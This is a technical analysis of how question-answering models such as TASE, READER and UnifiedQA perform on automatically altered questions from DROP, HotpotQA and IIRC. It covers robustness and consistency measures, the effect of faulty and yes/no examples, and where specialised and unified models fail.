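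None of these measures accounts for how far other models with the same original score fall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy goes from 80% to 75% on new images and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new images, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. The paper proposes fitting a curve β to the results of many ordinary models, so that β(F) is the score a typical model with original score F gets on the new test. A model's effective robustness is F′ − β(F), where F′ is its own score on the new test.

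Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, did this for more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the original test and 15 other datasets as the new ones. Geva and colleagues tested only two kinds of model per dataset, far too few to fit such a curve. The safest course is to report F and F′ alongside any measure of the fall. Someone who just needs correct answers to DROP-style questions would choose TASE whichever measure they looked at.

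### What counts as a correct answer

F1 can be stricter on the generated questions because each has only one accepted answer. Dua and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for each development question in DROP, and their scorer compares a prediction with all the accepted answers and keeps the best match. Part of any fall in F1 on the generated questions could therefore come from stricter marking, mainly for names and phrases, where people word the same answer differently.

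A model that writes its answers freely can also lose marks for wording. If the correct answer is "3" and the model writes "3 field goals", F1 is only 50. Wu and colleagues therefore scored chat models by whether the response contained a correct answer. This is more lenient, but it would also accept a response that named both galleries when the question was which one opened first.

### Consistency and the size of the set

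An average score can hide the pattern of mistakes within each set of an original question and its variations. Consistency is the share of sets in which the model answers every question correctly. Geva and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 80, so "kicker John Kasay" just passes when the reference answer is "John Kasay". Gardner and colleagues require an F1 above 80 on DROP, so the same answer fails.

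Consistency depends heavily on how many questions are in a set. The sets average 11.1 questions in DROP, 5.2 in IIRC and 2.6 in HotpotQA. These figures include the original question, so a DROP set has about ten variations. If a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a whole set of k questions right with probability p^k. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this gives:

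| Dataset | Average questions per set | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 11.1 | 31% |
| IIRC | 5.2 | 58% |
| HotpotQA | 2.6 | 76% |

The same rate of mistakes would make the model look more than twice as consistent on HotpotQA as on DROP.

Real mistakes are not independent, though. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 versions of each question, which differed in things like wording or spacing but not in meaning. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, independent mistakes would have produced the same answer to all 24 versions for 33% to 54% of the reviews. The actual figure was 81% to 94%. A model tends either to handle all the versions of a question well or to have trouble with several of them. This pattern is less certain for reasoning perturbations, which change what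 the model has to do, but the percentages in the table are still best read as an illustration of the effect of set size, not as a forecast.

Accuracy also limits consistency. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, work this out for pairs of one original question and one variation. Suppose there are n pairs and the model answers a of the 2n questions correctly. The number of fully correct pairs, c, can't be more than a/2, and it can't be less than a − n (or 0, if that is negative). A model with 90% accuracy must therefore have a consistency between 80% and 90%. If the correct answers fell at random, the probability of getting exactly c pairs fully right would be

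P(c | a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The top line counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, then the half-correct pairs, and then which question is right in each half-correct pair. The bottom line counts all the ways to get a questions right.

Johnson and Marasović define relative consistency as the sum of these probabilities from the lowest possible c to the observed one. A high value means that an equally accurate model would rarely be more consistent by chance. In their example with 100 pairs, one model has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and another has 75% and 55%. The second is better on both, but its relative consistency is only 37%, against 93% for the first, because its consistency is no higher than expected at its level of accuracy.

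The measure also separates two models from Gardner and colleagues' study with similar consistency scores. A sentence parser scored 17.3% and a reading model 17.6%, but the parser was right 55% of the time and the reading model only 40%. Relative consistency is close to 0 for the parser and 98% for the reading model. The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard, which they aren't. The results are also harder to interpret for sets of more than two questions, so Johnson and Marasović recommend pairs.

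On DROP, Geva and colleagues report a consistency of 35.7% for TASE and 5.1% for fine-tuned UnifiedQA. These figures are not comparable because TASE was not tested on the yes/no variations. It was tested on about 5,000 variations and UnifiedQA on more than 61,000, so UnifiedQA had to get many more answers right for a set to count as consistent.

Some researchers use "consistency" differently. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) defines it as the share of a question's versions that receive the most common answer. That makes sense for paraphrases, but a model that gave the same answer to "which came first?" and "how many years apart?" would get a perfect score despite being wrong at least once.

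### Constraint satisfaction

An answer constraint is a condition that the answer must meet, such as being a number. Each answer scores 1 if it meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and constraint satisfaction is the average of these scores. Geva and colleagues report it only for types of constraint with more than 50 examples. DROP's constraints cover 22.5% of the development questions, including some for which the method could not produce any new answers.

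TASE gave a number for at least 86% of the DROP questions that required one, far above its F1 on altered questions, so constraints are more useful as an extra condition for consistency. When Geva and colleagues added them to the contrast sets, TASE's consistency on DROP fell by 2 points, to 33.7%, and fine-tuned UnifiedQA's fell by 0.7 points, to 4.4%. These drops came from cases where the model passed every question with a known answer but broke a constraint on another question.

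### Separating bad questions from a different mix

Geva and colleagues also scored the models on a validated subset, the examples that crowd workers had approved, so that faulty questions would not lower a model's score. For DROP, the workers approved about 1,050 of the 1,235 examples they checked.

Rare rules also make up a much larger share of the validated subset than of the full set. To separate the effect of this difference from that of removing faulty examples, Geva and colleagues drew a sample from the full set with the same mix of rules as the validated subset and left any faulty examples in.

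| DROP questions | TASE | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.5 | 33.9 |
| Altered, full set | 54.8 | 8.1 |
| Altered, matched sample | 57.3 | 26.9 |
| Altered, validated subset | 65.9 | 28.4 |

The gap between the last two rows shows the effect of faulty examples, which is 8.6 points for TASE and 1.5 for UnifiedQA. The gap between the full set and the matched sample shows the effect of the mix of rules, which is 2.5 points for TASE and 18.8 for UnifiedQA, most of UnifiedQA's apparent drop. On the validated subset, the relative fall is 21% for TASE and 16% for UnifiedQA, so UnifiedQA looks slightly more robust than TASE, although it looked less robust on the full set.

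Geva and colleagues conclude that testers can use the generated questions without checking them, because the validated and matched scores are usually within ten points of each other and the original scores are much higher. This is reasonable for finding out whether a model's score falls, but less convincing for measuring how far it falls, since faulty examples account for about a third of TASE's fall on the matched sample. The gap can also be wider than ten points, as it was for UnifiedQA without fine-tuning, which scored 68.2 on the validated HotpotQA questions and 52.9 on the matched ones.

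### The yes/no questions in DROP

The mix matters so much for UnifiedQA because of AppendBool, the rule that adds a yes/no comparison. AppendBool examples make up 92% of the full DROP set, 21% of the sample that workers checked and about 23.5% of the examples they approved. Geva and colleagues did not score TASE on these variations because it cannot answer them, but they did score the fine-tuned UnifiedQA, although its DROP training had no yes/no questions.

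They don't give separate averages for UnifiedQA with and without AppendBool, but the published tables allow an estimate. Let Y be its F1 on the yes/no variations and R its F1 on the rest. If Y and R are the same in the full set and the matched sample, then

0.918 Y + 0.082 R = 8.1

0.235 Y + 0.765 R = 26.9

The solution is Y ≈ 6 and R ≈ 33. (With a share of 21% instead of 23.5%, R is about 32.)

This calculation assumes that the questions within each group are equally hard in both sets, which is only roughly true. PruneStep, the rule that removes a step, produces 68% of the other variations in the full set but about 49% in the matched sample. The score of 8.1 also has a margin of 3.8 points across three or four training runs. Across that range, Y varies from about 2 to 10, while R stays between 32 and 35. If the score is exactly 8.1, Y can't be above 8.8 whatever the value of R, because the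 yes/no questions alone would then push the average past 8.1.

Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score about 50. A score of 6 therefore suggests that the fine-tuned model hardly ever answers yes or no, so these questions mostly test the form of its answers rather than its reasoning.

Treating the yes/no variations the same way for both models changes the comparison:

| Treatment of yes/no variations | TASE | UnifiedQA, fine-tuned on DROP |
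|---|---|---|
| As published: left out for TASE only | 54.8 | 8.1 |
| Left out for both | 54.8 | about 33 |
| Included for both, with TASE scoring 0 on them | about 4.5 | 8.1 |

Including them for both models would put TASE's relative fall at about 95%, but leaving them out for both tests reasoning better. TASE then still loses 34% of its score, while UnifiedQA loses only a point or two, though TASE still gives far more correct answers.

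The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand support this reading, since none of their three strategies for DROP turns a question into a yes/no question. On those variations, Geva and colleagues' TASE scored 60.4, 23 points below its development score, and their fine-tuned UnifiedQA scored 30, 4 points below its development score.

All these falls remain uncertain because the original scores cover every development question in DROP, while the altered questions come from the 63.5% that the method could alter. Numerical answers are more common in that subset, so if UnifiedQA is weaker on numbers than on names, its original score on those questions is below 33.9. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the original test down to the questions that also appear in the altered one. Geva and colleagues do the same when they break down the results by rule, but not for the overall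 scores.

### Weighting and margins of error

In a plain average, a question with twenty variations counts twenty times as much as a question with one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this by averaging within each question first and then across questions. On DROP, this would help only partly, because most variations of a question with a numerical answer would still be yes/no comparisons. Averaging within each rule addresses that imbalance more directly.

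Variations of one question are also not independent evidence. The 61,231 altered DROP questions come from 6,053 originals, which come from at most 582 passages. Treating all the altered questions as independent would make the margin of error much too narrow. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* uses generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that allows for related answers within a group. A simpler way is to draw whole passages at random many times, with all their questions, and measure how much the score varies between draws.

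### Checklist for a fair comparison

- Score both models on the same altered questions and on the originals those questions came from.
- Decide in advance how to treat answers that one model can't produce, and apply the decision to both models.
- Report F1 for each rule, and state the weights behind any overall average.
- Print the original and altered scores next to every fall.
- With consistency, give the set size and the F1 threshold. Use pairs to compare datasets whose sets differ in size.
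- Ask people to check a sample from every rule, and compare the approved examples with an unchecked sample that has the same mix.
- Train several copies of each model, and group related questions when calculating margins of error.

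## Where specialised models fail and where they hold up

TASE and READER both do much worse on the altered questions, but they have trouble with different ones. For each rule, Geva and colleagues compared a model's F1 on the new questions with its F1 on the originals behind them. In round figures, they found:

| Rule | TASE on DROP | READER on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| PruneStep | almost 50 points lower | still high |
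| ReplaceArith | about 30 lower | no questions |
| ReplaceComp | 10 to 30 lower | lower |
| ReplaceBool | no questions | 80 to 90 lower |
| AppendBool | not scored | 80 to 90 lower |
| ChangeLast | unclear | unclear |

The ChangeLast scores were lower than the original scores on the full set but higher on the examples that crowd workers approved. DROP has too few approved examples for either result to be very informative on that dataset.

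The other figures are rough too. PruneStep supplies most of TASE's altered DROP questions, so it influences the overall fall most. Weighted by number of questions, the falls in the table average about 40 points, but TASE's overall F1 fell by 28.7. Both figures can be right only if TASE scored about 94 on the original versions of the altered questions, compared with 83.5 on the whole development set. The order of the rules is more reliable than the exact size of each fall.

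### Right on the long question, wrong on the short one

PruneStep ought to be the easiest rule because it mostly shortens questions. For example, it changes a question about adults in Cunter so that it no longer excludes seniors. Most DROP answers score either 0 or 100, so TASE's fall of almost 50 points means that it answered the longer question correctly and the shorter one wrongly in nearly half of the pairs or more.

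Subtracting the number of seniors from the number of adults requires the number of adults. If a model answers the subtraction question but can't give the number of adults, it probably reached its first answer through a shortcut, such as picking a number that appears near familiar words.

Tests of other specialised models give more direct evidence of this. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, split 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA into two simple questions each and checked the results by hand. When asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective, a model correctly answered 1999. But when asked which film that was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It may have picked 1999 just because it appeared near the band's name.

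Tang and colleagues tested three models, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. When a model answered a full question correctly, it still missed at least one of the two simple questions 50% to 60% of the time. More lenient marking lowered this to 38% to 49%. The models missed the first simple question much more often than the second, as one would expect if they were skipping the first step.

There are other possible explanations for TASE's results. DROP includes only questions that an older model got wrong, which would have filtered out many simple lookups, so TASE was trained on few of them. Its arithmetic head also assigns a sign to every number at once and never produces an intermediate result, so TASE could learn to pick the right two numbers for a subtraction without learning to give either of them as an answer. Faulty test questions explain some of the fall, but TASE still did worse than on the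 original questions when Geva and colleagues used only approved ones.

READER does well on PruneStep, although its span head is much the same as TASE's. Geva and colleagues suggest this is because a fifth of HotpotQA's training questions, the *train-easy* set, mostly need only one paragraph. This fits the idea that TASE lacked relevant training examples.

But a good average doesn't prove that READER follows the intended steps. DecompRC scored 77.6 F1 on Tang and colleagues' full questions and 75.2 and 70.8 on the simple ones, while CogQA did slightly better on the simple questions than on the full ones. Yet both missed a simple question about half the time when they got the full question right. READER could have the same problem, and Geva and colleagues don't report consistency for each rule. READER's task was also easier because it received only the two relevant paragraphs, while Tang and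 colleagues' models also received eight distracting ones.

### Yes/no questions

Unlike the DROP version of TASE, READER can answer yes or no, so AppendBool and ReplaceBool are a fair test of it. It loses 80 to 90 points on them, which leaves it with 20 at most, well below the 50 or so it would get by guessing at random.

On ReplaceBool, the correct answer always changes from yes to no. A model that treated "neither" like "both" would still answer yes, and its score would fall from 100 to 0.

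That can't be the whole explanation for AppendBool, where the correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, so a model that always answered yes would get some questions right. READER probably answered with something other than yes or no, such as the number that the original question asked for. The odd "If" wording of many of these questions may be part of the reason. When ChangeLast produced yes-or-no questions, usually in more normal English, READER answered yes or no at least 92% of the time.

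These two rules could account for nearly all of READER's overall fall from 82.2 to 49.9. If it scored 0 on them and 82.2 on everything else, its average would be about 50. (This assumes that the 1,060 HotpotQA examples missing from the published counts are spread across the rules like the rest.)

On IIRC, TASE falls from 69.9 to 33.7 on the altered questions, 77% of which come from AppendBool. It scores 41.2 on the sample with the same mix of rules as the approved examples, where AppendBool's share is about 38%. The calculation used earlier for UnifiedQA gives TASE about 29 on the yes/no questions from AppendBool and 49 on the rest, most of which come from PruneStep. These estimates are loose because scores vary by two to four points between training runs, but they suggest that TASE has trouble with both groups.

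### What holds up

The models usually give the right kind of answer, even when the answer itself is wrong. TASE gave a number for most of the DROP questions that needed one. On IIRC, when the constraint required a yes or no, it gave one at least 92% of the time, though there were only 52 such questions. Segal and colleagues found that TASE chose an unsuitable head for only 3.7% of ordinary DROP questions with several answer spans.

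Choosing the wrong head does cause some mistakes. *Question Directed Graph Attention Network for Numerical Reasoning over Text* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from NumNet+, another model built for DROP. The question is how many months passed between Mengistu Haile Mariam becoming head of state and Ethiopia closing a US military mission. The dates are February and April 1977, so the answer is 2, but NumNet+ used its count head and answered 3. Chen and colleagues think the words "how many" caused the mistake.

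TASE also keeps much of its ability to do arithmetic. If it started near its usual 83.5 on the questions behind ReplaceArith, a loss of 30 points would leave it with over half the new answers right. UnifiedQA, which has no arithmetic head, scored almost 0. TASE only has to replace a minus with a plus to turn a difference into a sum.

Some researchers don't count using a calculator as numerical reasoning. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022) excluded models that do this from their comparison in *Exploiting Numerical-Contextual Knowledge to Improve Numerical Reasoning in Question Answering*. That makes sense for testing whether a neural network can calculate, but the calculator is an advantage for someone who just wants the right answer.

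However, the heads don't protect a model from unfamiliar numbers. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested NAQANet, which Dua and colleagues released with DROP. They multiplied the numbers in each passage by a random factor between 11 and 100, but only in the model's internal representation, so that the correct answers stayed the same. On questions about the longest, largest or shortest of something, F1 fell from 67.7 to 32.0. Adding a number from 1 to 20 instead lowered F1 by only 3.6 points. *Have You Seen That Number?* also found that later DROP models failed on numbers outside the range in their training data.

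### Six models on damaged questions

Geva and colleagues changed questions in ways that still made sense. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, instead removed information that a model should need and checked how many of its answers were still right.

The evaluation covered six models and used 6,848 development questions from DROP. Of these, 5,850 have a number as the answer and 998 are comparisons, identified by words such as "larger". NAQANet, MTMSN, TASE and NumNet+ have separate heads for different kinds of answer. GenBERT had extra training on numerical data and writes out its numbers, and NeRd writes a short program that is then run.

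In one test, they shuffled the words of the question. In another, they kept only the first few words. In a third, they swapped the passage for one belonging to a randomly chosen question. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Encoder | Original | All words shuffled | First five words only | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | GloVe word vectors | 45.7 | 37.2 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| MTMSN | BERT-large | 78.0 | 50.0 | 22.8 | 11.0 |
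| NeRd | BERT-large | 79.0 | 61.1 | 25.7 | 14.4 |
| GenBERT | BERT-base | 73.3 | 55.8 | 19.2 | 11.6 |
| TASE | RoBERTa-large | 79.2 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| NumNet+ | RoBERTa-large | 79.8 | 45.6 | 22.5 | 9.4 |

A high score on shuffled questions is a bad sign, as it is on other damaged input, but a weaker one, because most people could still answer "Kick field did many Kasay how goals?" NeRd's score of 61.1 therefore shows that it depends little on word order, which isn't the same as using a shortcut.

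Al-Negheimish and colleagues also tried a milder shuffle that kept groups of three words together, and TASE still scored 71.8 and NeRd 74.4. For the single-word shuffle, they grouped the questions by how many numbers the passage contained. Across the four groups, TASE scored between 29 and 39 and NeRd between 58 and 65, with no clear trend. The two models that use RoBERTa lost more than most of the others, so some of the difference may come from the encoder rather than from how the model produces its answer.

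The models' scores on the shortened questions are harder to justify. The average question has 12 words, and nobody could answer one that stopped after "How many years did it", yet the six models scored between 19 and 26. Subtracting two random numbers from the passage gives the right answer only 1.8% of the time, and picking a random answer in proportion to how common it is in the training data is right 2.5% of the time.

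Common answers explain some of this. Given five words of each question, NeRd got 31% right when the answer was one of the ten most common and 22% right otherwise. Having fewer numbers to choose from also helps. TASE scored 29.1 when the passage had 12 numbers or fewer, and 17.4 when it had more than 23. Some questions are also so short that five words include nearly the whole question.

### Comparing things without the passage

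Most of the answers that survived a change of passage were names or phrases rather than numbers, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues looked at the comparison questions separately. Besides the random passage, they tried giving every question the same unrelated passage, and replacing the passage with "This is a sentence." The last column shows the range across these tests. (MTMSN could not process the single sentence, so its range covers only the other two.)

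| Model | Comparisons answered correctly, out of 998 | Share still correct without the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| NAQANet | 635 | 95–98% |
| NeRd | 758 | about 72% |
| TASE | 829 | 56–63% |
| MTMSN | 728 | 56–58% |
| GenBERT | 704 | 25–57% |
| NumNet+ | 807 | 16–28% |

NAQANet's result undermines an earlier finding. Wallace and colleagues had credited the model with excellent numerical reasoning, partly because it scored 89.0 F1 on comparisons between two options when its average on DROP was only 49.2. If it gives nearly all the same correct answers without the figures, that score isn't good evidence that it compares numbers. (The fall when Wallace and colleagues changed the numbers does show that NAQANet uses them for some other questions.)

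There are at least two ways to answer such questions without reading the passage. One is to use general knowledge, such as that a county will normally have more people than households. Another is to use a pattern in how people wrote the questions. Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *NumNet*, noticed that the option named first is often correct. Question writers would change only the wrong option, turning "Germans or English?" into "Germans or Irish?". In one of their examples, an improved version of NAQANet chose "under the age of 18" both when asked which of two age groups was larger and when asked which was smaller. ReplaceComp is designed to catch this mistake.

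TASE probably uses the passage for many comparisons and picks one of the options when the passage doesn't help, so its result is less damning than it looks. It kept only slightly more of its correct answers than a model choosing randomly between two options, which would keep about half. But it lost only 10 to 30 points on ReplaceComp, whereas a model that always repeated its old answer would lose almost everything.

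NumNet+ keeps far fewer than half, so it must often give an answer that is neither of the two options, even though it has the same encoder as TASE and almost the same original score. Specialised models with similar scores can therefore fail in quite different ways, and a result for one may not apply to the others.

### Does the number graph make the difference?

Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that NumNet+ depends more on the passage because of its number graph. It inherits this from NumNet, the model that Ran and colleagues designed. Every number in the question and passage becomes a point in the graph, and the links between points record which number is larger. The model then updates the vector for each number using the vectors of the numbers linked to it:

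v_i′ = ReLU(W v_i + b + (1/n_i) Σ_j α_j W_ji v_j)

Here v_i is the current vector for number i, and n_i is how many numbers link to it. The weight α_j, between 0 and 1, reflects how relevant number j seems. The matrix W_ji depends on which of the two numbers is larger and on whether each comes from the question or the passage. W and b are learned during training, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After several rounds, the vector for "44" can contain information about where 44 ranks among the other numbers.

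Recording which numbers are larger in the graph helps the model answer comparison questions. When Ran and colleagues replaced the graph with one that linked all the numbers without this information, F1 on those questions fell from 80.4 to 75.9. A model that relies on the graph could plausibly go wrong when the passage has the wrong numbers or none at all.

But Ran and colleagues also changed the training in two ways that could have the same effect. They added copies of comparison questions with the two options swapped, which makes picking the first one less useful. And when an answer appeared in both the question and the passage, they trained the model to take it from the passage. After such training, a model given an unrelated passage would tend to take its answer from that passage, which contains neither option. TASE can take its answer from the question, so it can still pick one of the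 two. The code for *NumNet+* builds on NumNet's and may include both changes.

Chen and colleagues' results also raise doubts about how much NumNet+'s graph matters. They built a similar model, also with RoBERTa-large, whose graph records each number's type and which names appear in the same sentence as it. Adding links that show which numbers are larger or smaller didn't improve the model in early experiments, and without them it still beat NumNet+ by 1.4 F1 on DROP's development set. These results concern accuracy with the right passage, so they don't rule out that NumNet+'s graph discourages it from answering without the right passage. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested only the version with the graph, so checking this would require training NumNet+ with and without it, keeping the rest of the training the same, and testing both versions on the wrong passages.

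## Where unified models fail and where they hold up

UnifiedQA copes better with altered questions as released than after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning raises its score on the original questions. Geva and colleagues tested it both ways on each dataset, with these F1 scores:

| Dataset | Version | Original | Altered, full set | Altered, approved | Consistency, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
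| DROP | as released | 28.2 | 34.9 | 38.1 | 4.4% |
| DROP | fine-tuned | 33.9 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 5.1% |
| HotpotQA | as released | 68.7 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 38.4% |
| HotpotQA | fine-tuned | 74.7 | 61.9 | 60.3 | 40.2% |
| IIRC | as released | 44.5 | 36.5 | 61.1 | 28.1% |
| IIRC | fine-tuned | 50.2 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 28.6% |

On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned model loses 12.8 points and the released model loses 3.5. On IIRC, they lose 29.8 and 8.0 points respectively. The one exception to the pattern is the HotpotQA sample with the same mix of rules as the approved examples, where the released model scored 52.9 and the fine-tuned model 58.7. The released model's score on this sample is hard to explain, since it scored above 65 on both the full set and the approved examples.

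The fine-tuned model is slightly ahead on consistency on all three datasets, so consistency doesn't follow the pattern either. Getting half the yes/no variations of a question right raises a model's F1 but not its consistency. Consistency also requires a correct answer to the original question, and the fine-tuned model is better at the original questions.

HotpotQA allows the fairest comparison with a specialised model, because READER and UnifiedQA can both answer yes or no. READER fell from 82.2 to 49.9, while the fine-tuned UnifiedQA started lower and finished 12 points higher. On the approved examples, though, UnifiedQA led by only about 2 points, 60.3 to 58.1. On the approved IIRC examples, it tied with TASE at 45 after starting almost 20 points behind. UnifiedQA therefore starts lower and drops less, but it doesn't clearly give more correct answers once the faulty questions are removed.

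### Results by rule

Geva and colleagues describe the results for each rule in round figures and don't separate the two versions of UnifiedQA:

| Rule | F1 on the new questions |
|---|---|
| PruneStep | at least as high as on the originals |
| ReplaceBool | holds up |
| ReplaceComp | 10 to 30 points lower |
| AppendBool | 10 to 30 points lower |
| ChangeLast, on DROP | about 65 points lower |
| ReplaceArith | almost 0 |

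UnifiedQA differs most clearly from TASE on PruneStep, the rule that shortens questions. TASE lost almost 50 points on the DROP questions shortened this way, but UnifiedQA can give the number of adults in Cunter at least as well as the number excluding seniors. Its training included many simple lookups from SQuAD, where most questions ask for a single fact.

UnifiedQA also had an advantage in the scoring. The reading model that supplied the correct answers for PruneStep was trained on SQuAD and BoolQ, as UnifiedQA was, so both learned from many of the same examples which phrase to pick out and where to end it. Crowd workers' checks remove wrong answers, but they don't remove this advantage in wording.

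On ReplaceBool, where READER lost 80 to 90 points, UnifiedQA held up. The original questions all have the answer yes, so a model that always answered "no" would have failed them. UnifiedQA must therefore be reacting to the change. It might interpret "neither" correctly, or it might have learned to answer "no" whenever a question contains a negative word. Results on ReplaceBool can't show which explanation is right, because the rule never produces a "neither" question whose answer is yes.

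ReplaceComp is about as hard for UnifiedQA as for TASE. Training on many datasets doesn't seem to stop a model from confusing "larger" with "smaller".

UnifiedQA is weakest at arithmetic, scoring almost 0 on ReplaceArith. It gives a number for at least 86% of the DROP questions that require one, so the low score comes from wrong numbers rather than answers of the wrong type.

Models that have to write out their answers can still do arithmetic. GenBERT works this way and, with its extra numerical training, gets most DROP questions right. In *Teaching Broad Reasoning Skills for Multi-Step QA by Generating Hard Contexts* (2022), extra pre-training on multi-step questions with generated passages also improved general text-to-text models (two sizes of T5 and one of BART) by 5 to 8 points on Geva and colleagues' set of altered DROP questions.

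### When a low score looks like robustness

The figures for ChangeLast and ReplaceArith come from the same dataset, and both rules can produce questions that need a calculation. On ChangeLast, UnifiedQA's score falls by about 65 points, so it must have scored at least that much on the original questions, roughly twice its average on DROP. Many of those original questions probably asked for a comparison, such as which of two galleries opened first, and could be answered with a name from the passage.

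ReplaceArith starts from questions that already need addition or subtraction. UnifiedQA probably did badly on those too, so its score would have had little room to fall. A drop from 5 to 0, for example, would be only 5 points. TASE fell by about 30 points on the same rule but probably still got more than half of the new questions right. UnifiedQA gets almost none of them right, yet it could look like the more robust model at arithmetic if only the falls were compared.

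(The fall of 65 points is itself doubtful, because DROP has so few valid ChangeLast questions.)

AppendBool has the same problem. A fall of 10 to 30 points is much smaller than READER's 80 to 90, but the fine-tuned UnifiedQA still lost most of its score. It averages only 33.9 on DROP, and the earlier estimate put it at about 6 on the yes/no questions.

A weak model can score higher when the questions change. The released UnifiedQA rises from 28.2 to 34.9 on DROP, where 92% of the altered questions are yes/no questions. Random guessing would score about 50 on those, well above the model's score on the original questions, so replacing hard numerical questions with yes/no ones can raise its average without any better reasoning. Its consistency is only 4.4%, or 2.2% when the answer constraints are included.

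The rise on IIRC, from 44.5 on the original questions to 61.1 on the approved ones, may have a similar cause. About 30% of IIRC questions have no answer in the text. A model that is poor at recognising them gets a low score on the development set, but a method that has to compute a new answer is likely to exclude most of them.

### What fine-tuning on one dataset costs

Fine-tuning made UnifiedQA less likely to answer yes/no questions with a yes or no. Geva and colleagues used yes/no constraints to measure the share of answers in the right form, which fell from 94.7% to 76.3% on HotpotQA and from 65.4% to 38.9% on IIRC, though the IIRC figures come from only 52 questions.

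They suggest this happened because fewer than 10% of the questions in either dataset have yes/no answers. After thousands of examples that call for a name, a date or a number, the model writes one of those by default. Leaving BoolQ out of UnifiedQA's original training had a similar but much stronger effect.

The rarity of yes/no questions can't be the whole explanation. READER and TASE were trained on the same two datasets, and they answered yes or no in at least 92% of these cases. READER has a separate head for choosing the type of answer, so training on spans doesn't directly compete with training on "yes" and "no". In UnifiedQA, the same text generator produces every kind of answer, so training on one dataset can affect all of them. This difference would fit the results, but nobody has tested it by adding a type head to UnifiedQA.

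The cost is visible in the F1 scores too. The calculation used earlier for DROP gives these rough estimates:

| Model | Yes/no questions from AppendBool | All other altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA on DROP, as released | 35 | 35 |
| UnifiedQA on DROP, fine-tuned | 6 | 33 |
| UnifiedQA on IIRC, as released | 24 | 78 |
| UnifiedQA on IIRC, fine-tuned | 7 | 65 |
| TASE on IIRC, fine-tuned | 29 | 49 |

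On DROP, nearly all the decline is on the yes/no questions. Fine-tuning made almost no difference on the other altered questions, although it added 5.7 points on the original ones. What the model learned from DROP doesn't seem to have carried over to altered versions of DROP's questions.

On IIRC, the fine-tuned UnifiedQA scores well above TASE on all but yes/no questions. But the reading model supplied about 97% of the correct answers in that column, so the marking favours UnifiedQA more here than anywhere else. The drop from 78 to 65 could also mean that fine-tuning changed the wording of the model's answers rather than its comprehension.

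Even the released model scores below the 50 expected from guessing on the yes/no questions. If half of its yes/no answers were right, a score of 35 would mean that it answered yes or no about 70% of the time. As with READER, the odd "If" wording may partly explain the low score.

Results from Khashabi and colleagues suggest that UnifiedQA sometimes gives the wrong form of answer to unmodified questions as well. They tested it on 312 yes/no questions from the reading dataset MultiRC, where it scored 59.9. A T5 model of the same size trained only on BoolQ scored 91.7. The BoolQ model had presumably learned to answer yes or no to everything, which works for these questions but not for datasets that need other kinds of answers, such as DROP, where it scored 0.4. UnifiedQA has to work out the form of the answer from each question. Making the model larger doesn't reliably solve this, since the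 version with 3 billion parameters scored 62.6 on the same questions, slightly more than the version with 11 billion.

### A bias towards small numbers?

On DROP, UnifiedQA met the two ReplaceArith constraints on the size of the answer at different rates:

| Version | Sum turned into a difference: no larger than the old answer | Difference turned into a sum: at least as large as the old answer |
|---|---|---|
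| As released | 83.0% | 67.4% |
| Fine-tuned on DROP | 81.8% | 65.9% |

Geva and colleagues interpret the gap as a bias towards small numbers. There are 100 constraints of the first kind and 825 of the second, so a gap of 16 points is unlikely to be chance.

But a model with no bias towards small numbers could produce the same gap by copying numbers from the passage. Suppose the passage contains 400 and 150. If the original question asks for the total, 550, the new one asks for the difference, and the answer must be no larger than 550, so copying either number meets the constraint. If the original asks for the difference, 250, the new one asks for the total, and the answer must be at least 250. Of the two numbers, only 400 meets that constraint.

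The constraint on differences is therefore easier to meet without calculating. Since UnifiedQA gets almost no ReplaceArith questions right, copying is at least as plausible an explanation as a preference for small numbers. A better test would count how many of UnifiedQA's wrong answers to ordinary arithmetic questions are too small and how many are too large.

### Contrast sets written by experts

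The contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand avoid some of these problems, because no reading model supplied the answers. Khashabi and colleagues tested the released 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA on four of them. Besides BoolQ and DROP, the four include Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell who or what a phrase refers to, and ROPES, which tests whether it can apply a cause and effect described in one text to a new situation.

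| Contrast set | Questions | UnifiedQA | Best earlier model trained on the dataset | Best T5 trained on one seed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 461 | 80.4 | 71.1 (RoBERTa) | 78.6 (BoolQ) |
| ROPES | 974 | 45.5 | 32.5 (RoBERTa) | 48.2 (RACE) |
| Quoref | 700 | 55.3 | 55.4 (XLNet) | 61.0 (SQuAD 1.1) |
| DROP | 947 | 40.1 | 54.2 (MTMSN) | 37.0 (SQuAD 1.1) |

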